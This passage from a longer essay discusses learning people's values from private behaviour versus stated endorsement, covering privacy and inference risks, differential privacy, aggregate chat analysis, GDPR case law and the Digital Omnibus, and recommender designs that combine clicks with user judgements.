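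The town official has more to lose from exposure than most people. His private conduct is better evidence of his values than his speeches are, but only because his neighbours would punish him for speaking honestly. If a system inferred from his appointments that he opposes the norm, and a colleague found out, he could lose his job. Private data is therefore most dangerous to the people whose values a system would most misjudge from their public statements.

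To serve a reader's considered values, a system has to learn when he clicks from habit and what he finds hard to resist. A company that wanted to keep him reading until two in the morning would need the same information. The model's design doesn't prevent it from being used against him, so the company's promises about how it will use the model matter a great deal.

### Deciding which impulses are one's own

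Even if a company infers a user's values accurately, prevents leaks and uses the inference kindly, the user might still object that it is up to him to decide what his late-night clicks mean. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. A company that records the craving as one of his values takes a side in a conflict he is trying to settle for himself. Nagel's defence of reticence suggests a similar objection, since choosing which thoughts to express is part of who a person is.

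In a study by Zhao and colleagues, a program flagged it as a problem that one participant spent time cooking with friends when he had research to do. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that the cooking was bad for him, and he remembered wondering, "Do I have a problem?" Another participant was delighted with what the program had inferred, and thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion.

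These reactions suggest that people can benefit from an outside view of themselves as long as they can reject it. The entitlement is strongest against a company that decides what a user's impulses mean and acts on that decision where he can't see or correct it. It can't mean that people are always right about themselves, because they aren't, and it doesn't settle how they should treat others, as Huck Finn's case shows.

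### Benefits, and data without names

One reply to these objections is that people benefit from being understood. Zhao and colleagues had 12 people rate actions that an AI agent proposed for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on facts about the task. Both kinds of action were equally useful immediately. But the benefit went to volunteers who could see and rate the results, so the study is weaker support for collecting data from people who never agreed to it, especially if an advertiser is the one who benefits.

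A second reply is that a company can learn what people value in general without knowing anything about a particular person. It can remove names, or publish only totals. This helps with training an assistant for everyone, but not with tailoring a feed to one person.

Removing names protects privacy less than it seems to. Zaman and Garimella had removed users' descriptions of themselves, yet when the model settled on a user's correct country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. Several such guesses together narrow down who a writer could be, though guessing only that she is a Brazilian woman doesn't identify her. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* found that only 5.8% of the privacy research it surveyed covered this kind of indirect inference.

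Totals are safer than individual records, and how much safer can be measured mathematically. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they enjoyed a humiliating post this week. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

Someone who enjoyed such a post says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says it with probability 1/4. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the reader enjoyed one. But the researcher can still estimate p, the share of people who did, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say "yes", the estimate of p is 30%.

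This method satisfies differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Its general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

M is the procedure that produces the published result, and S is any set of possible results. Under the inequality, one person's data can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually a less accurate result. In the coin example, the ratio is at most 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Asking the same person twice with fresh coins doubles ε, and the ratio can then reach 9.

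Differential privacy's guarantee covers only the effects of including a person's data in a dataset, not what others can learn about him from everyone else's data. Dwork often uses the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes can now raise his premium, even if he took no part in the study.

The same would be true of a version of the Facebook model trained with differential privacy. It would protect the volunteers' likes, but anyone could still use it to guess the sexual orientation of a stranger who had refused to volunteer. A finding that people who open cruel threads at midnight are usually lonely would also apply to a reader who had contributed no data. Differential privacy is a good answer to worries about contributing data, but it barely addresses the objections to inferring people's traits and using those inferences.

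### Studying conversations in aggregate

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system meant to show how people use Claude without employees reading their conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, then checks the descriptions for private information.

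Clio relies on these layers of filtering and doesn't offer a mathematical guarantee like differential privacy. In 2025, researchers at Google published a related system, Urania, that does. Both limit what analysts see, but a machine still has to process every conversation in the sample. Whether that is acceptable depends on what users expected when they wrote their messages, however good the filtering is.

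Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) used similar methods on 700,000 conversations from one week. About 308,000 involved some subjective judgement, and from these the researchers identified 3,307 values that Claude had expressed. The values varied with the subject. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they discussed controversial events.

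The study was mainly about Claude's values, but it also looked at those that users expressed. People often explain themselves to an assistant when nobody they know is watching, so these conversations may be the closest thing to private endorsement that anyone can collect on a large scale. They are still a selective record, because someone asking for help with a complaint to their landlord will mention fairness more than someone asking for a recipe. They also don't show what people do afterwards.

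### How companies use chats

AI companies may also use these conversations to train models, not just for aggregate research. OpenAI's published policies have let it train on ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but exclude business customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and generally for 30 days if they didn't. The switch on the consent screen was already set to "on". Experience with retirement savings plans suggests that users' acceptance of a default like this may be weak evidence of what they want.

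Meta began using conversations with its AI to personalise posts and advertisements in December 2025, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. It said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target ads. This usefully limits how Meta uses the conversations, but models can infer these traits from conversations about other subjects, as Lee and colleagues' results for non-political comments show.

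In early 2026, OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT for some American users. It said it would match ads to the topic of a conversation without showing the conversation to advertisers, and would keep ads away from sensitive subjects. Even with these protections, somebody asking for advice could reasonably wonder whose interests the system is serving.

### When people know they are being studied

There is also a practical objection to learning values from private behaviour:

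1. Private behaviour is valuable evidence because people believe that nobody whose opinion matters to them is watching.
2. If people know that a system learns their values from it, they will stop believing this.
3. So once people know about the system, it loses the evidence it was built to use.

If this is right, a company could keep the evidence only by collecting it secretly. Secrecy would make the consent objection much stronger, and a single leak could make people more guarded than before. The company also couldn't claim that users endorse a policy that works only while they don't know about it.

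The second premise is partly true. Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism dropped immediately after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the American government monitored. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners, and found that, after the revelations, searches fell most for terms that people had rated as sensitive both personally and to the government. Part of the fall came from searches about health.

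These studies concern governments, which can arrest people, so a feed or an assistant may have a smaller effect. Other evidence suggests that many people barely react. Chuai and colleagues detected no increase in reputationally risky likes when X hid likes from most other users. In Zaman and Garimella's histories, 52% of the messages with personal information came in the first half of a user's messages, so people disclosed almost as much in the second half as in the first.

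Perhaps people don't mind being watched by a machine, because its opinion doesn't matter to them. But they may also have forgotten that their data is being collected, or never have understood that it was. If so, a company that discloses its policy deep in its terms of service gets unguarded behaviour for much the same reason as one that collects data in secret.

The self-defeat argument is therefore too strong as it stands. People don't always change their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it, though they are more likely to when its inferences could harm them. But even a small change could badly distort the evidence if it is concentrated among the people with most to hide. Suppose 10% of a town's residents privately read criticism of the discriminatory norm, and half of them stop when they learn that a system is tracking it. Total reading in the town would hardly change,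 but the system would miss half of the critics, probably including the official.

People might also start performing for the system. Shirali's music listener refuses songs to teach an algorithm what to play, and the reader could open worthy articles at breakfast to improve his profile. The system would learn something about how he wants to be treated, but it would no longer be observing the unperformed behaviour that made private data attractive.

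### What European law protects

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information about health, sexual orientation, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs. Companies generally can't process it unless they meet a further condition, such as getting the person's explicit consent. A system that infers people's values will often infer beliefs of this kind.

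In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how far this protection extends. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) explains that a Lithuanian official objected when an ethics commission planned to put his declaration of private interests online. The declaration named his spouse, which could reveal his sexual orientation. The Court ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal such a trait only indirectly. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, says in *data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be 'special category' data* that the ruling covers traits that someone could work out by comparison or deduction.

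The ruling fits what models can do, but its limits are unclear. A spouse's name reveals sexual orientation fairly directly. If a liking for Britney Spears or a question about Linux can also reveal a sensitive trait, the ruling might cover almost any record of behaviour. Courts could apply it only to inferences that reach a certain level of accuracy, but a company that made unreliable guesses about people's religion might then escape the rule.

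The Court further limited the use of such data in October 2024. According to Chrysostomides' *Data protection judgment in case C-446/21 Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland*, the Court held that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it obtains, without limits on time or type.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think data protection law still does too little about inferences. In 2019, they proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before making a high-risk inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* connects the proposal to people's ability to control their identity and self-presentation.

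The test would be useful in the reader's case. The site could probably show that he is likely to open another thread, but it would have much more trouble showing that midnight clicks are a reliable basis for calling him cruel, and he could dispute the label. However, testing an inference for accuracy requires something to check it against, and for values the best available check may be to ask the person.

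EU institutions are now considering changes in the other direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and several other digital laws to reduce costs for businesses (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected a narrower definition of personal data but would allow companies to train AI on sensitive data with safeguards.

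In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, the privacy group noyb criticises the member states' position, which it says would generally let companies use personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent, including data that people entered decades ago. The position mentions the existing right to object, but noyb considers this no real safeguard because the right would apply anyway. If noyb is right, a company could train on years of private behaviour by people who had no idea at the time that anyone would use it to learn their values.

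The proposal isn't law. The European Parliament must settle its position before final negotiations can begin, and its members have submitted over 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on December 7, 2026, that talks in the Parliament had paused because its largest political group was split. Until the institutions agree, the existing GDPR and the Court's broad reading of it remain in force.

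## Methods that combine behaviour with endorsement

Several methods use behaviour and endorsement for different purposes instead of always ranking one above the other. For example, a system can learn from clicks but let an explicit complaint override them. The methods differ in which evidence takes priority when the two conflict, and each gives wrong results for some people.

### Three posts and one weight

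The simplest method is to average a measure of behaviour with a measure of endorsement. Suppose a site has three posts it could show the reader of humiliating threads. For each one, it predicts how likely he is to click and how he would rate it, from 0 to 1, if asked whether it was worth seeing.

| Post | Chance of a click | Stated value | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread mocking a stranger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
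| A friend's news | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Report on local housing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The thread ranks first by clicks, and the housing report ranks first by stated value. When the two measures are combined, whoever sets the weights determines which post ranks first. If stated value has weight w and clicks have weight 1 − w, the thread leads when w is below 1/3, the friend's news leads when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the housing report leads when w is above 2/3.

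The same weight can also give different results if people use the rating scale differently. A more cautious rater might give the three posts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The order of preference is the same, but an equal mix would now tie the thread with the friend's news at 0.60. Users would therefore learn very little from a site's promise to give clicks and opinions "equal weight".

### Using complaints to interpret clicks

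In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) wanted to replace weights that designers pick by hand. They treat whether a user values a post as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and their model estimates the probability that he does, given everything he did with the post. To connect behaviour to value, they need one "anchor", an action whose meaning they assume. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who clicks it values the tweet.

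A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an anchor helps. Out of 1,000 posts, users value 500 and click on 300. They had clicked on 20% of the posts they marked "See less often". If those posts are typical of the 500 that users don't value, then users clicked on 20% of that 500, or 100 posts. The other 200 clicks went to posts they value, so there is a 67% chance that users value a post they clicked on.

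But people often open a post to find out whether they want it, and complain afterwards. If they had clicked on 45% of the marked posts, the same arithmetic would give 225 clicks on unwanted posts and 75 on valued ones. A click would then seem to show that the user probably doesn't value the post.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with three days of data on Twitter notifications. Their model initially assumed a 50% chance that a user valued a notification, and a click lowered the estimate to 32%. After they added a link between clicking and complaining, a click raised it to 65%. Watching a video raised it to 77%, replying to 93%, and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95%.

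These figures look sensible, but they depend on further assumptions. The researchers assumed that users valued half of the notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose and none of those it sent at random, so they assumed from the start that the algorithm did much better than random selection. They note that people sometimes reply because a post made them angry, so 93% seems high for a reply. They suggest comparing the model's estimates with survey answers, but they report testing only whether the estimates fit their expectations.

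If a user clicks on a post but also presses "See less often", the method gives priority to the button press. This works for someone who notices at the time that he doesn't want the post. The reader of humiliating threads usually regrets them the next morning, when he is unlikely to go back and press the button, so his clicks and the time he spent reading would count as evidence that he values them. Pressing the button is an explicit and private judgement, but it can be as hasty as a click.

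### Counting return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, don't ask users anything. Their idea, which they developed at Meta, is that a visit of real value keeps bringing a person back, while an impulsive one brings him back only briefly. They write the rate at which someone opens a site at time t as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

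Here μ is the person's underlying rate of visits, and the sum runs over his past visits, each at time t′. α₁ and α₂ measure how strongly each visit draws him back through impulse and through lasting value, respectively. β₁ and β₂ measure how fast these two pulls fade, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster. In the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the pull from impulse has fallen to 2% of its initial strength and the pull from lasting value to 37%.

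The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a site can separate impulse from lasting value given enough visits. It could then rank posts by lasting value alone. In simulations, this gave users the most value possible, while ranking by a blend of impulse and value gave them roughly half as much when the two differed even slightly.

The conditions are hard to meet. What the site shows can't depend on when the person visited before, and a feed that updates after every visit would probably violate this. One test also used about a million simulated visits by a single user, which would take 280 years at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar people.

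This method gives later behaviour priority over earlier behaviour and doesn't use endorsement, so it will misread any habit that lasts. If the reader has come back every night for three years, the model would probably classify the threads as good for him. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, and in their simulations the method couldn't separate the two pulls when both faded at the same speed.

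The researchers also warn against making visits the goal, because a company that maximised daily users might do so with moreish posts, which bring people back too.

### Letting users edit the list

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets people say more directly what they want. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that the app lists topics based on a user's activity and lets the user edit the list. Instagram began testing this for its short videos in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June.

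Instagram infers a list of each user's preferences from their behaviour, and the user can then correct it, so endorsement overrides behaviour wherever a user makes a correction. There is little public evidence on how many users do this. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes tests of ways to make the list easier to reach, such as dragging down the home screen, which suggests that the company thought too few people were finding it.

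A list of topics that a user has never opened is only a record of his clicks. Even if he has looked at it and left it unchanged, that may be weak evidence that he endorses it, since many employees stay in whatever retirement plan their company puts them in. Topics are also a crude way to state a value. A user who dislikes watching strangers humiliate each other could remove "celebrity gossip", but strangers also do this over cooking, parenting and parking, and he may like all three subjects.

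Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, suggest asking people to judge what they saw over a longer period. A site could show readers a summary of the past month, give them time to think, and ask how well it matched their goals. This would suit them much better than a button under each post, because they would answer when they weren't tempted. However, each reader would give only about twelve answers a year, so the site would still need clicks to choose among thousands of posts.

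### Collecting the values behind a choice

A rating of a post, or of a month of posts, doesn't show why somebody gave it. One way to find out is to interview people about their values, as Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman did in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and politics. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked each person how an assistant should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

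If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of what that person looks for when making such a choice. Participants could edit the card until it seemed right. The process produced a card for 97% of participants and typically took 15 minutes.

The cards draw on behaviour, but only as people remember it, and people decide what goes on their own card. A man who pads his expenses could sincerely produce a card about honesty. The method would probably work better for the town official. In a confidential interview he could describe how he treats the families the norm excludes, and the card would record what he pays attention to when they come to his office.

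To find out how the values were related, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They ranked the values with PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B, and value C wiser than A, then C gets some credit for A's win over B. As more people took part, this ranking moved "informed autonomy" to the top for the abortion question, while a simple count of votes would have moved it down slightly. Participants with experience of the decision expressed this value more often than any other. That is encouraging because the system had no information about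 who the experts were, but the value came up in only about 13 of 60 conversations.

When two values conflict, the method favours the one that most people consider wiser. In about 4% of cases, the researchers found no agreement and left the conflict out of the graph. Afterwards, 89% of participants said the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

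Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that the graph is right, though. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing other participants a story in which someone's values change in the opposite direction. If most of them also said this person had become wiser, the arrows would mainly reflect GPT-4's skill at writing stories.

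### Reasons and roles

The moral graph is the main working example of what Edelman and colleagues call "thick models of value". A thick model records what a value is for, where it applies and how it relates to other values. Somebody may put work before family out of ambition or because of pressure, and a ranking of preferences would be the same in both cases. A thick model of the woman who visits her difficult father would record whether she goes out of duty or for pleasure.

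Under Edelman and colleagues' approach, a value that someone holds for reasons overrides a craving, and behaviour is useful mainly for showing which values guide people's choices. They compare the approach to a grammar, which limits the form of what people say but not the content.

The comparison makes the approach sound more neutral than it is. The paper discusses several ways to decide what counts as a norm. One requires that a community accepts the norm in practice, and the town's discriminatory norm would pass that test. Another requires that people can justify the norm to each other, and the town's norm would probably fail. A designer has to choose between these tests, and the choice determines how the system treats the families. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

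Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected by an AI system negotiate the standards it should meet in its role. A narrow tool might have to meet only the criteria for its task. Different systems could follow different standards, so people wouldn't have to agree on one set of values for every system.

Behaviour can still guide the details, but the agreed standard takes priority when the two conflict. A navigation app can learn from a driver's habits that he hates motorways, but his speeding doesn't entitle him to routes that avoid the police if the standard rules them out.

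The weak point is the negotiation. For the reader's feed, it would include readers, people who post, advertisers and the strangers in the threads, and the strangers are the least likely to hear about it. If the town council negotiated standards for an AI system that screens tenants, and only the people who usually attend came, they might simply write the discriminatory norm into the standards.

### Missing and strategic answers

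Any method that uses endorsement needs people to answer questions, and many won't. Suppose a site asks 1,000 users whether they want fewer humiliating posts. Twenty reply, and 16 of them say yes. That is 80% of the replies, but the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%, depending on what the other 980 think. Collecting more replies from the same sort of people would barely help.

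Choosing participants to match the population helps with differences in age or politics, but less with other differences. Everyone who helped build the moral graph had signed up for a website for online studies and was willing to discuss values with a chatbot. The researchers also don't know whether their method would work in countries with very different cultures.

People may also change their answers to get a better result. In the example of the three posts, when w is 0.3, the thread scores 0.66 and the friend's news scores 0.63. If the reader raises his rating of the friend's news from an honest 0.7 to 1.0, the news scores 0.72 and moves to the top. That does little harm in his own feed, where he gets what he wanted. But if everyone's ratings decide a shared ranking, people who exaggerate gain influence over people who don't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this kind of incentive among their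 objections to aggregating preferences.

People can click strategically too. In simulations from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users generally did best when they adapted by clicking less, while the platform did best when users kept clicking at a fixed rate. If real users behave similarly, a company may profit from keeping them unaware of how their clicks affect the feed.

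### When the system changes the answer

Each of these methods can also alter what it measures. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people form preferences partly by acting and answering questions. After making a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference before.

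This can make a bad mixture look like a good one. Suppose the site shows the reader humiliating threads for a year, and he gets so used to them that his stated value for the mocking thread rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In an equal mix, the thread now scores 0.70 and ranks above the friend's news. The company could cite the smaller conflict between his clicks and his opinion as proof that it understands him.

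Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern both how well a system satisfies people's preferences and how it influences those preferences over time. People should endorse the changes on reflection, and the system should not manipulate them. This is a better aim than keeping preferences fixed, which would prevent anyone from acquiring a taste for opera. But the system might also have influenced the reflection people use to judge the changes.

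A designer could keep the reader's answers from before the year began and ask him about the changes since then, or compare him with similar people who had used another feed. Together, these checks could show that the feed had probably changed his opinions, though not which of his opinions is better. He could then decide whether he minded the change.

### Who sets the weights

All of these methods require someone to decide how much each kind of evidence counts. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge that the designer defines "value" by choosing the anchor. Agarwal and colleagues decided to count a lasting pull as valuable. Someone had to choose the standard of civility even for the simulated Twitter feed, which used it only to break ties.

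Stray and colleagues warn that designers tend to fix the problems they can see, which favours their own circles and moral views. They describe a food delivery charity whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff designed its matching system together. The system modelled each person's priorities and used those models to cast votes on where deliveries should go. The people who built it reported that the results were better distributed and that participants considered them fairer.

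That is a good model for a charity where everyone affected can take part. A feed with a billion users would need representatives, and someone would have to choose them. Its operator could at least publish the feed's weights so that users could argue about them.

### Personal taste and effects on others

Another option is to use private behaviour for some matters and public endorsement for others. The system would follow people's private choices in matters of personal taste, and norms that people can defend publicly in matters that affect others. This resembles Sagoff's distinction between consumers and citizens. The system would therefore not treat anyone's desire for cruelty as a reason to be cruel.

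The boundary depends partly on scale. One driver's liking for quiet streets is a matter of taste, but Stray and colleagues point out that driving directions can create congestion in calm neighbourhoods. A system that serves the same harmless preference for thousands of people can cause harm to others that none of those people would cause alone.

The case of the man who reads humiliating threads falls on both sides of the boundary. The threads hurt the people in them, so the public norm against humiliation should determine whether the site promotes them. His lost sleep is mostly his own business, so under the rule the site should follow his private choices, but he sets a limit at breakfast and overrides it at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel's theory doesn't rank choices that conflict in this way either. Dividing decisions by subject protects the people in the threads, but the site still needs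 another rule to decide which of his choices about bedtime to follow.

The official's case is easier. His private choices don't decide how the town should treat families, because that affects other people. The speeches don't decide it either, because the council probably couldn't defend the discriminatory norm to the families it excludes. A system for the town would therefore treat the families equally, as the official does in private. It could reach this result without examining his appointments, so he wouldn't risk exposure.

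A dating app in the same town is a harder case. Suppose residents accept 20% of profiles from most families, but only 18% from the families that the norm excludes. Choosing a partner is about as personal as a choice can be. But the app shows each user only the ten profiles they are most likely to accept. If the profiles differed in no other way, the app would never show members of the excluded families, and a small difference in people's choices would become complete exclusion.

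The rule can handle this by letting users decide whom to accept, for any reason or none, while requiring the app to follow a publicly defensible norm when choosing whom to show. The app could show profiles from the excluded families in proportion to their share of its members. Users would see a few more people they turn down, which seems a minor drawback.

What the app should do is less clear if a user asks for a filter that hides those families. He would say he is only describing his taste, and the app wastes everyone's time by ignoring it. A member of one of the families could reply that the filter makes it effortless to treat them as the town always has. Both descriptions are accurate, so the division by subject doesn't settle whether the app should offer the filter. The app's members could negotiate a standard, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, but most of them might vote for the filter.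 They would then have to defend it to the people it hides, and "that's just my taste" justifies one person's choice about dinner much better than it justifies a feature for the whole town.
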